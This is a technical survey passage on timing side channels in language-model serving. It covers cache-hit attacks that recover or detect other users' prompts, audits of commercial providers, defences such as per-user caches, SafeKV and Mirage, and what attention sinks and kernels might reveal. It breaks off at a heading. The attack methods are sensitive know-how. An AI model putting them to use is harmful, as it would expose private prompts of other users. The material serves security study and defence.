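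Some applications also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning to an earlier one. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so they are easy to tell apart. Song, Pang and colleagues tested whether they could detect questions linking a particular person to a particular illness in GPTCache, a popular implementation. With five probes, they detected 95.4% of these questions, but also got a false alarm in 15.2% of cases where the victim had asked about the same person and a different illness. This attack reveals information about a prompt's meaning, but the leak comes from the stored answers, not from attention.

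### The audit of commercial services

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for caching in September and early October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which other customers were extremely unlikely to have sent. One account submitted a prompt, and another then submitted one with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for fresh prompts, using a significance level of one in 100 million to detect caching.

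They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which converts text into vectors for uses such as search. OpenAI shared its chat model's cache only within a customer's organisation, as did Anthropic, the eighth provider.

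The audit showed that hits and misses had different time distributions, which is easier than classifying a single request. For single timings, the average precision was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and it fell to chance as the prompt or the matching part became short. A customer with a copy of a long document could therefore have checked whether it had been processed before, but the results give little evidence that they could have recovered unknown text.

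Whether timing reveals a cache hit may depend heavily on prompt length, as tests of DeepSeek illustrate. The audit found no timing difference with 5,000-token prompts, even though DeepSeek's responses showed that they had hit the cache. Song, Pang and colleagues saw a clear difference with documents of 12,000 tokens or more. The two groups also measured under different conditions, so length may not be the whole explanation.

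Cache hits showed that prompts with the same beginning but different endings could share cached work in OpenAI's embedding model. This is possible only if each token attends solely to earlier ones, so Gu and colleagues concluded that the model used this kind of attention mask, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The timing did not reveal how strongly tokens attended to one another.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before publication. Song, Pang and colleagues had separately reported a timing difference in GPT-4o mini to OpenAI. By late December the difference was no longer stable, although OpenAI's interface still reported cache hits. These results describe the services as they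 were in 2024, and a provider can change its caching policy without announcing it.

The open-source project vLLM also had a timing leak, which it patched in version 0.9.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025). The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), reports that once the matching prefix reached eight tokens, an attacker could identify cache hits with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Song, Pang and colleagues estimate that eight tokens save only about 0.36 ms on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the test system probably had very little timing noise. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, a score that assumes an attack would be complex.

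### Caches that reuse passages from the middle

A prefix cache saves little time when the shared text comes after private text. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A patient's details might come first, followed by a public page about a medicine. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a correct guess of a 300-token document saved 17.68 ms when the text before it also matched, but only 0.06 ms when it didn't.

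Newer systems such as LMCache can reuse the stored document anywhere in a prompt. The stored keys and values are then slightly wrong because they depend on the text that originally came before them, so the system recomputes some of them. Sun and colleagues found that the time this takes rose in steps with the document's length. Each full chunk of 256 tokens added about 38.6 ms, and each leftover token added about 0.13 ms. They say the pattern can reveal the length of a hidden prompt to within 30 tokens, though elsewhere in the paper they claim single-token precision.

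They also tried to recover the private words just before the shared document. They say a correct guess reduces recomputation, so the reply starts sooner. They tried to recover ten tokens from each of 50 hidden templates and 15 private questions, and every attempt succeeded. Replies to correct guesses were typically about 104 ms faster.

However, the attacker chose each token from a list of only 21 candidates, and the researchers made sure that the right one was on it. The attacker timed each candidate three times, which gives the reported 63 requests per token. Choosing from 21 candidates takes 4.4 bits of information, compared with 15 for 32,000 candidates. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can use timing to pick the right token from a short list, but not that the attacker could produce such a list. If a language model included the right token 90% of the time, it would do so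 ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that free-form questions would need much longer lists and many more requests.

Their most dramatic example may not require the new type of cache. An attacker who knew the template of a medical prompt guessed the patient's condition, and the right guess cut the time from about 1,155 ms to 98 ms. The template came first and the shared document came after the condition, so a correct guess made the entire beginning of the prompt match. An ordinary prefix cache could therefore produce the same speedup.

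As a defence, Sun and colleagues make the system do the maximum recomputation at the boundary, whether or not the guess is right. In their tests this removed the speed advantage of correct guesses, which then took about 190 ms instead of 42 ms. They also pad the private text to a whole number of blocks to hide its length. This added less than 5 ms, but they measured it with blocks of 16 tokens. With the 256-token chunks from the attack, the padding would average about 128 tokens and add roughly 17 ms at their measured rate.

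### What separate caches cost

The simplest defence is to give every user a separate cache. Other people's prompts then can't produce a hit, but users still benefit when they continue a conversation or send the same document twice. vLLM can do this by including an extra value, called a salt, in the fingerprint, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks.

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches for each user to keep most of the benefit, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. That depends on the application. Chu and colleagues measured reuse in three collections of prompts. In a set of multi-turn chats, reuse was 31% from the same user and 9% from other users. In a set of unrelated tasks, it was 63% from other users and none from the same user. Separate caches would also lose much of the benefit in an application that puts a long system prompt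 before every message.

Chu and colleagues found that separate caches increased time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on Llama-2-70B. In conversations on two much larger models, the increase was 50% for Qwen-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. Yan and Zhang measured increases of 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model.

A smaller change is to share tokens only in groups, so that the attacker has to guess several together. When Song, Pang and colleagues raised the minimum group size from one token to four, the recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49%, and the number of requests per token rose from about 215 to 471. This makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it, and an attacker who already has a copy of a long document can still check whether it has been processed before.

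### Sharing only what seems harmless

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, keeps each new block private until a background check finds nothing sensitive in it. Simple rules look for things like telephone numbers, a small language model examines the rest, and the main model handles uncertain cases. Users don't wait for the check, because it only determines whether others may reuse the block later.

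In the conversation test, SafeKV reduced the extra delay from 50% to about 12% on Qwen-235B and from 118% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1. It processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did. On average, an attacker couldn't reliably distinguish cache hits from misses on sensitive text in over 94% of the measurement periods.

The remaining failures are a serious concern because a classifier mistake can put private text in the shared cache. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples of personal data, but only about 50% on longer prompts where context determined what was sensitive. Stronger models exceeded 90% on these longer prompts. SafeKV also makes a block private again if the pattern of requests looks suspicious, but Chu and colleagues say in one place that an unusually high ratio of users to hits triggers this safeguard, and in another that an unusually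 low one does. *CacheSolidarity*, by Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), also isolates prefixes selectively to reduce the performance loss from protection.

### Delaying suspicious hits

A provider could instead keep the shared cache and delay cache hits so they take as long as misses. This still saves GPU work, but users lose the faster replies. Random delays are a poor compromise because an attacker can average them out. Yan and Zhang propose Mirage, a defence that adds a delay only when someone appears to be searching for hidden text.

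An attacker who knows how a prompt begins must try many different continuations to guess the rest. Mirage counts these continuations for each user and each sensitive beginning. With the default settings, the first continuation gets a normal reply, and a second one soon afterwards triggers the defence. Mirage then delays every reply for that beginning to around the 97th percentile of miss times. It delays the whole stream by the same amount, because holding back only the first token would release the next few in a burst.

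With Mirage, the median time to first token for ordinary public prompts stayed within 1.5% of the undefended system's. A single request for a sensitive cached prompt still took about 150 ms, but this rose to 418 ms during an attack. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of Song, Pang and colleagues' method fell from 92.4% to 0.2%.

Yan and Zhang also prove a limit on what an attacker can learn. If a secret contains H bits of information and each probe reveals at most C bits, a reliable attack needs roughly H/C probes or more. Mirage aims to make C very small. The proof rests on three assumptions:

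- All the attacker's guesses count towards the same sensitive beginning, and the delay is already active.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens give no further clue about whether there was a hit.
- The distributions of first-token times for hits and misses differ by no more than a small amount, δ. No test can then have an advantage greater than δ, and a probe reveals at most δ bits.

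The proof doesn't establish how small δ is in practice. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to distinguish delayed hits from misses, and estimated δ at 0.06 from its AUC of 0.53. At that rate, a token with 15 bits of uncertainty would take about 250 probes, but a better classifier could find a larger difference. In another of their tests, a classifier that used only the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model. The same rough conversion gives a δ of 0.26, or fewer than 60 probes for the same token. That AUC also casts some doubt on the assumption about later gaps.

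The first assumption depends on how the service counts its users. Mirage pools anonymous visitors but keeps a separate count for each authenticated account, so someone with fifty accounts would apparently get fifty guesses without delay. The counts decrease over time, and the count for a beginning that has just triggered the defence drops below the threshold after about 138 seconds without probes. Yan and Zhang argue that the cached entry would usually be gone before a patient attacker finished the search, but this argument is weaker for services that keep their caches for hours or days.

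## What are attention sinks and anchor tokens, and how much do they depend on the prompt?

An observer could learn much more about a prompt from attention weights than from a prefix cache hit, which doesn't depend on those weights. The weights could reveal where the prompt's sections begin or which passage the model used for its answer. But much of the attention pattern is the same for nearly every prompt, and that part reveals nothing about any particular one.

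An attention map shows one head's weights as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. In many maps, a bright first column stands out most because tokens throughout the text put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

### Why the first token attracts so much weight

Softmax makes every token distribute a total weight of one, even when none of the tokens is relevant to the head. Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 tokens and they all score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and the output is the average of all the values, which mixes irrelevant information into the token's vector. Now suppose the first token scores 9 and the others still score 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.89 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.11. If the first token's value is close to zero, the output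 shrinks to about a ninth of what it was, so the head adds little irrelevant information.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues discovered the effect while trying to run models on endless text (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. With the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book. (A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead, the perplexity fell to 5.40. The worked example shows why losing the first token raises perplexity so much, since every other weight becomes about nine times larger without it.

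The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since the perplexity was 5.60 with line breaks in their place. Xiao and colleagues explain that every later token can attend to the first ones, so a model easily learns to use them as sinks. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps a few initial tokens along with the recent ones, which let several models process 4 million tokens or more.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, studied how the first token gets its high score. In LLaMA3-8B, its key is shorter than other tokens' keys but matches their queries strongly because it points in nearly the same direction. Its value is also small, as the worked example requires. They also trained small models and found that the training data determined where the sink appeared. The sink moved to the second token when they replaced the first two tokens of every training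 text with random ones, and to the second or third position when they always put the same token there.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks may also be useful, because they keep information from different tokens from mixing too much as it passes through the layers. Sinks seem to form differently in different models. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the sink in Llama-2-7B appears suddenly around the second layer, where the first token's vector also becomes much longer. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to several components, but finds that other models have sinks without one or another of these components, so no single mechanism explains all sinks.

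### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues count an attention head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. They measured this on 100 sequences of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

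The subject of the text made almost no difference to attention sinks across 17 kinds of data. Even meaningless strings of tokens produced sinks in most heads. The exception was a single token repeated 64 times. In Mistral and LLaMA models, this repetition gives every position the same vector, so the first position no longer stands out.

These percentages depend on the definition and tend to fall as sequences get longer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which assigns each head a single role, classifies 35% to 63% of heads as first-token sinks in the models it studies.

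### Models that need no sink in the text

If sinks exist because the attention weights must add up to one, removing that requirement should remove them. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between zero and one independently of the others. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, while the loss on held-out text rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

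Newer models achieve something similar with smaller changes. In gated attention, a small learned gate can shrink a head's output, so the head no longer needs a sink for that. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarises results by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. Without the gate, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. With the gate, the average fell to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters.

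OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models keep softmax but give it somewhere else to put the weight. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, each head has a learned number, the sink logit, which enters softmax alongside the tokens' scores. The model then discards the weight that this extra entry receives. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink of this type is equivalent to multiplying every ordinary weight by the same gate:

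new weight = old weight × σ(log Σ exp(sⱼ) − b)

Here the sⱼ are the tokens' scores, b is the sink logit and σ is the sigmoid function. For the three-token example from the first section, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting b = 2 gives a gate of 0.60. The weights fall from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.399, 0.147 and 0.054, keeping the same ratios but summing to 0.60 instead of 1.

Kimi K3 has a context window of a million tokens. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size state instead of storing a key and value for each token, and the other 24 use gated attention. Some recent designs therefore have a weaker attention sink at the first token, though an observer could have learned little about the prompt from it anyway.

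### Separators, repeated text and distant facts

Other patterns depend more on the content of the prompt. An anchor token is a later token, such as a separator or heading, that receives much attention from many of the tokens after it. On the attention map it appears as a vertical line that begins partway down. Gu, Pang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such lines at full stops and line breaks. The tokens that attract this attention differ between models and typically have no fixed position. In the translation model NLLB-200, a token's type matters more than its position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the tag naming the language and punctuation marks consistently receive high attention. None of these findings covers headings, so it is less certain that headings act as anchors.

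Many heads concentrate on nearby tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B mostly attended to recent tokens, while the higher layers attended heavily to the first token. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a diagonal line next to the main diagonal of the attention map.

Repeated text produces a different diagonal, farther from the main one. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a prompt contains "Maria Alvarez" and later "Maria", such a head attends to "Alvarez". When a paragraph occurs twice, the head's attention moves through the first copy as the model processes the second. This forms a diagonal line, and its distance from the main diagonal shows how far apart the copies are.

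Retrieval heads search the whole context for relevant information, such as a date given fifty pages earlier. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why attention looks erratic in these heads and regular in others. If a head's query changes little from one token to the next, the head tends to keep reading the same token or to move along steadily. If the query changes a lot, the scores must change too, and the attention can jump anywhere. The paper's examples, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, include a Qwen head with very similar successive queries and keys (0.99 and 0.96, where 1 means identical direction) that produced a clean diagonal. The paper also describes a seasonal pattern, in which attention returns to the same places at regular intervals when the input is periodic.

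The table orders these patterns from least to most dependent on the prompt.

| Pattern | Where the weight goes | What its position could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First-token sink | The first token | Almost nothing |
| Recent-token window | The last few tokens | Nothing beyond the length |
| Anchor token | A separator or heading | How long the parts of the prompt are |
| Repeated-text diagonal | The token after an earlier copy | Whether text repeats, and how far apart the copies are |
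| Retrieval | A relevant passage anywhere | Which part of the prompt the model is using |

### How many bits a pattern can carry

An observer who sees a pattern perfectly gains at most its entropy. If the pattern takes position i with probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If every prompt has an attention sink at the first token, the sink's position has zero entropy. An observer already knows where it is, so measuring its position more accurately or more often gives no new information.

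Suppose a prompt has 1,024 tokens, divided into 64 blocks of 16, and a separator is equally likely to be in any block. An observer who learns which block contains the separator gets log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the separator marks the end of a pasted document, the observer also learns the document's length to within 16 tokens. An observer who can only tell which eighth of the prompt contains the separator gets 3 bits. If three separators can occupy any three different blocks, there are 41,664 possible arrangements, and learning the arrangement gives about 15 bits.

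Prompts are rarely this unpredictable. If half of them share a short template that puts the separator in the first block, and the separators in the rest are spread evenly over the other 63 blocks, the entropy falls to about 4 bits. A separator at the end of a fixed system prompt gives no information to an observer who knows that system prompt. All these figures assume that the observer can see the separator's position, which attention weights don't automatically reveal.

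The first-token sink can also carry a little information about the prompt, because it doesn't always form at the same depth. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) looked for the first layer in which at least half the heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token, averaged over later tokens. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40. If those proportions hold in general, an observer who learned the layer would gain at most 0.72 bits about the prompt, and would still have to work out what distinguishes the two groups.

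### How stable the patterns are

*Attention Sparsity is Input-Stable* (Luo, Chen et al., ICML 2026) measured how concentrated attention is in four video-generation models. The measure was the smallest fraction of a layer's attention map that contains 80% of the total attention. This fraction varied greatly between layers, but within a layer it was nearly the same across five prompts.

They also give a theoretical reason. More unequal scores make attention more concentrated, so they use the variance of the scores as a stand-in for concentration. They prove that, with high probability, this variance differs between two inputs of n tokens each by at most a constant for that layer times a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Four times as many tokens would therefore roughly halve the bound. But the proof assumes that the tokens of both inputs come from the same distribution, which is much of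 what one would want to show.

The finding may not carry over to language models, because video generators process far more tokens and five prompts per model is a small sample. It also gives little information about which parts of the map matter, only how much of it does. Luo and colleagues' method fixes the amount for each layer in advance but chooses the blocks anew for every input. If a layer always selects 10 of 64 blocks, the number of blocks reveals nothing, but there are about 150 billion ways to choose them, so the choice could in principle carry up to 37 bits. Real choices vary much less because some blocks, such as the one with the sink, are almost always selected.

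The evidence for language models supports the same conclusion, though it is less precise. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares attention maps from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and observes that heads tend to keep the same type of pattern when the input changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 77% to 87% of heads kept the same assigned role across different samples of inputs.

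A head can keep its type of pattern while the details change. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on 72 million attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code models, and used it to group similar maps. The maps in one group all had diagonal lines, but their position and strength varied with the code. When the researchers fed the models random tokens, most of the recognisable structure disappeared. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that sinks survive random input, so the structure that disappeared is more likely to depend on what the text says.

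Even sinks move in some models. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over many steps instead of generating one token at a time. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which these models' sinks shifted, appeared and vanished from step to step.

### What complete attention maps reveal

A side channel that exposed attention could reveal no more than the attention maps do. Someone who had the maps would know the prompt's exact length, because each token has its own row and column, and could see strong anchors as vertical lines. No published study appears to have measured how well an unknown prompt's layout can be recovered from its attention maps, though researchers have used the maps to predict other things.

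Katzy and colleagues tried to predict whether a code model's next token was correct, using only the group that each head's attention map belonged to. They were right 55% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *CodeTD* (2026) uses attention maps to detect invented code, which tends to have weaker connections to the prompt than correct code does. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention maps to infer whether a text was in the training data. We can infer little from these results about how a prompt is organised.

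Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test in *SparLeak*, a study of models with sparse attention. As a benchmark for their attack, they gave a classifier the true record of which tokens each head had selected. The classifier could see how often tokens were selected, but not their exact weights. It identified the illness in a medical query, out of 60 possibilities, 83% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model and the selection method. If the 60 illnesses are equally common, that accuracy requires at least 4.3 to 5.9 bits of information, out of a possible 5.9. For the topic of a financial question, with five options, accuracy was 89% to 98.6%. Other attributes were harder to identify in some configurations, with accuracy as low as 60% for blood type, which had eight options.

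So selection patterns can reveal a great deal about a prompt's content, even though many heads keep the same general behaviour. The classifier combined all layers and heads, and Chen and colleagues removed differences in the total amount of attention, so it did not rely on the query's length alone. However, the setup made classification considerably easier. They trained the classifier on queries from the same collection and built the medical ones from templates. Every query also came with the same system prompt, which the attacker knew, so a given position always stood for the same word. With an unfamiliar system prompt, the attacker would not know which words the selected positions stood for.

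## Does the attention pattern change the running time when every token is attended to?

Attention patterns can reveal a prompt's content, but in dense attention they should have almost no effect on the running time of the kernel, the program that computes attention on the GPU.

### One block at a time

The simplest way to compute attention is to store the score of every pair of tokens. For 64,000 tokens, that is about four billion scores per head, far too many to keep on the chip. FlashAttention, the family of kernels that most systems now use, instead goes through the keys and values in blocks, often of 128 tokens, and keeps only a few running totals for each query.

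Softmax complicates this because exponentials of large scores can overflow. Kernels therefore subtract the highest score from all the scores first, which doesn't change the final weights. But the kernel doesn't know the highest score until it has seen every block, so it uses the highest one so far and corrects its totals when a higher one appears. Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo (2026), in *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention*, set out the standard procedure. For each block, the kernel does the following:

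1. It multiplies the query by the block's keys to get the scores, s.
2. It compares the highest of these with the running maximum, m, and takes the larger as the new maximum, m′.
3. It multiplies the running sum, ℓ, and the running output, O, by e^(m − m′), which adjusts them to the new maximum.
4. For each token in the block, it adds e^(s − m′) to ℓ, and adds the same number times the token's value to O.

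After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

The three-token example from the first section had scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose each token is its own block and the kernel starts with the last one. After the first block, m = 0, ℓ = 1 and O = (1, 1). The second block raises the maximum to 1, so the kernel multiplies the old totals by e⁻¹ = 0.368 and adds the new block's terms, which gives ℓ = 1.368 and O = (0.368, 1.368). The third block raises the maximum to 2, and the same step gives ℓ = 1.503 and O = (1.135, 0.503). Dividing O by ℓ gives (0.755, 0.335), the same output as before.

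If the kernel starts with the token that scores 2, the maximum never rises. The standard procedure still multiplies the totals by 1 at every block, so both orders take the same number of operations.

### Why a sink costs the same as an ignored token

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) calculates the clock cycles that an attention kernel needs on NVIDIA's B200 GPU, using formulas that don't include the attention scores. For M queries, N keys and vectors of d numbers, the two matrix multiplications take 4MNd/8192 cycles and the exponentials take MN/16. When M, N and d are all 128, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, and reading the operands from on-chip memory takes another 768, though the kernel overlaps much of this work.

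Wu and colleagues also count the smaller steps, such as finding the maximum and rescaling the output. On an AMD MI355X, they estimate 2,304 cycles for all the softmax work on 256 queries and 128 keys. This estimate also depends only on the sizes.

Suppose one token is a sink with a score of 12 and its neighbour has a score of −3. For each query, the kernel performs 128 multiplications to compute a token's score, one exponential, and 128 more multiplications to add its weighted value. It does the same work for both tokens, although the sink's weight is more than three million times larger.

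The length of the prompt determines how many times the kernel repeats this work. A prompt of 8,192 tokens has 64 groups of 128 queries and 64 blocks of keys. The causal mask lets the kernel skip combinations in which every key comes after every query, so 2,080 remain for each head. The mask depends on the tokens' positions, so neither their content nor the attention weights change this number.

The number of operations is therefore constant, but this doesn't guarantee constant running time. The values could change how fast the hardware runs, and some newer kernels skip work when the attention scores allow it.

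### Power and clock speed

A chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the same number repeatedly switches fewer circuits than multiplying by different numbers, so the power draw depends on the data. If the chip reaches its power limit, it can lower its clock speed, which makes the same operations take longer.

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied pairs of matrices with 16,384 rows and columns on an A100 GPU. When all the entries in each matrix were the same, the GPU drew about 239 watts and performed 19.4 trillion operations a second. With random entries, it drew 398 watts, about 67% more, and performed 18.6 trillion operations a second, about 4% fewer. One multiplication therefore took about 0.47 seconds with random entries, compared with 0.45 seconds when the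 entries were the same.

With random entries, the A100 drew almost its full power limit of 400 watts. A similar test on an AMD processor supports the idea that the limit matters. Random entries raised that processor's power draw from 158 to 188 watts, only about two-thirds of its limit, and the running time hardly changed.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, stayed below the limit by using smaller matrices, with 2,048 rows and columns, the largest power of two that did not consistently make their A100 slow down. Different inputs changed the power draw by up to 38%. Zeros, sorted values and numbers with similar bits reduced it, while a wider spread of random values made no significant difference. The average running time for each number format stayed consistent to about a microsecond.

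That does not rule out a small effect. At the A100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, a multiplication of this size takes about 55 microseconds, so one microsecond is nearly 2% of the total. But the experiment shows that a large change in power need not noticeably change the speed.

Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. They found the effect by accident while comparing two ways to train mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. One method seemed faster only because the test had filled its weights with different numbers. They then timed matrix multiplications of a fixed size on a B300 GPU, changing only the values of the weights. The tests included a grouped version, which performs eight smaller multiplications together.

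| Values of the weights | Grouped multiplication | Single multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, fixed size | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zero | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zeros reduced the time by 39% in the grouped version and 21% in the single one. However, each figure is the median of only five timings from a single run, which tested the cases in a fixed order. Tao and colleagues did not record the power or clock speed, so they can't say what caused the differences. In a separate stress test, B300 GPUs slowed down at their power limit. Their median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and work per second fell almost in proportion. But that test varied the sizes of the matrices, not their values.

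Real prompts won't produce a contrast as strong as the one between all zeros and random numbers. The two random distributions are a better comparison, and their times differed by only 2% and 4%, which could be measurement noise. The experiment also changed the model's weights, which stay the same for every prompt on a deployed model. A prompt changes only the numbers that the model multiplies by those weights, along with the queries, keys and values in attention.

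A strong attention sink leaves other tokens with small weights, but many kernels store these in a 16-bit format that can represent very small numbers. A weight of 0.0001, for example, doesn't round to zero, and its bits can vary as much as those of 0.5. In formats with eight bits or fewer, small weights may round to zero, so the attention pattern could have a larger effect on power.

Even a 4% change in the speed of attention would be hard to detect with an ordinary prompt. On the GPU from the earlier worked example, which sustains 400 trillion operations a second, attention takes about 22 ms of the prefill for 5,800 tokens. Four percent of that is about 0.9 ms, the same delay as adding 18 tokens to the prompt. A lower clock speed would also slow the rest of the model, making the total delay larger but harder to attribute to attention.

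### When FlashAttention-4 leaves out a step

The standard procedure rescales the running totals at every block, although this is only necessary when the maximum rises. FlashAttention-4 goes further and leaves out the rescaling even after a rise, unless the rise is large. Zadouri and colleagues give this rule for updating the output:

O′ = e^(m − m′) · O + Σ e^(s − m′) v, if m′ − m > τ

O′ = O + Σ e^(s − m) v, otherwise

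Here v is a token's value, and τ is usually log₂ 256 = 8. GPUs compute these exponentials in base two, so a rise of 8 in the maximum would shrink the old totals by a factor of 256. In the ordinary units of the softmax formula, the threshold is about 5.5. If the rise is smaller, the kernel keeps the old maximum and lets some exponentials exceed 1. It uses the same maximum for the running sum, so the final division still gives the correct weights.

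Suppose four blocks have maxima of 3, 9, 10 and 15 in base-two units. The running maximum rises three times after the first block, but FlashAttention-4 rescales only at the fourth, where the difference from the original 3 is 12. It doesn't rescale at the second and third blocks because 9 and 10 are within 8 of 3. If the blocks came in the opposite order, it would never rescale.

The number of rescalings therefore depends on the scores, and so on the prompt. This means the kernel branches on secret data, which constant-time programming forbids. According to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*, Tri Dao, one of the kernel's designers, said in a talk that the rule reduces rescaling operations roughly tenfold. The remaining rescalings could in principle slow down some prompts more than others.

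Skipping the rescaling probably saves very little time. In Wu and colleagues' count for the AMD chip, rescaling takes 256 of the 2,304 cycles of softmax work, or about a tenth of a microsecond at typical clock speeds. Skipping it may save no time in FlashAttention-4, which assigns this step to a separate group of threads so that the main calculation doesn't have to wait for it. Threads also run in groups of 32, each thread handling one query, and the whole group rescales if any of its queries requires it. The timing would therefore at best reflect many queries combined.

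Attention sinks probably reduce the variation further. If the kernel starts at the beginning of the prompt, it processes the sink's high score in the first block, and later scores seldom exceed it by 5.5. If it starts at the end, it reaches the sink last and may rescale there, but it would do so for nearly every prompt. Only prompts with unusually high scores elsewhere would stand out.

Other new kernels replace the running maximum with a guess and correct the guess only when it fails. Wu and colleagues use the maximum of the first block as the guess. If a later score is too high for the number format, the kernel raises the maximum and adjusts the totals, which they say happens very rarely.

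The kernel in Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, has a much slower correction. For attention with a causal mask, it also uses the maximum of the first block, then checks whether the totals stayed within a safe range. If they didn't, it recomputes the attention for a group of 256 queries. This roughly doubles the time for that group, so each failure would be far easier to detect than an omitted rescaling. How much these failures could reveal depends on how often ordinary text causes them.

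For attention without a mask, Stashuk and colleagues subtract a constant, chosen in advance, from the scores. The kernel then never has to rescale, and the number of operations no longer depends on the scores. They made this change to increase speed, but it also removes a possible timing leak. However, models that generate text need causal masking, and the kernel is designed mainly for training.

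### Skipping blocks with low scores

Yuan, Shinn and colleagues (2026), in *BLASST*, let the scores affect the amount of work much more directly. Their method computes the scores for every block, but skips the rest of the work if they are too low to matter. The rule is

skip the block if (block maximum − running maximum) < ln λ

where λ is a threshold that the operator chooses. With λ = 0.001, ln λ is about −6.9. Suppose the kernel has already seen a sink with a score of 12, and the highest score in the next block is 4. The difference is −8, so the kernel skips the block. Even its highest-scoring token would have had only e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003 of the sink's weight. If the running maximum were 6 instead, the difference would be −2. The token would have e⁻² ≈ 0.14 of the top token's weight, and the kernel would process the block.

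During prefill, skipping a block saves the exponentials and the multiplication by the values. The kernel still loads the values, because memory speed isn't the bottleneck. During decode, the kernel doesn't load a skipped block's values from the GPU's main memory, so the attention pattern affects which memory addresses the GPU reads as well as how much work it does.

The kernel skips a block only if the block contributes to none of the queries in the group. If even one query has a high score for that block, the kernel processes the block and saves no time on it.

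### Why the order of the blocks matters

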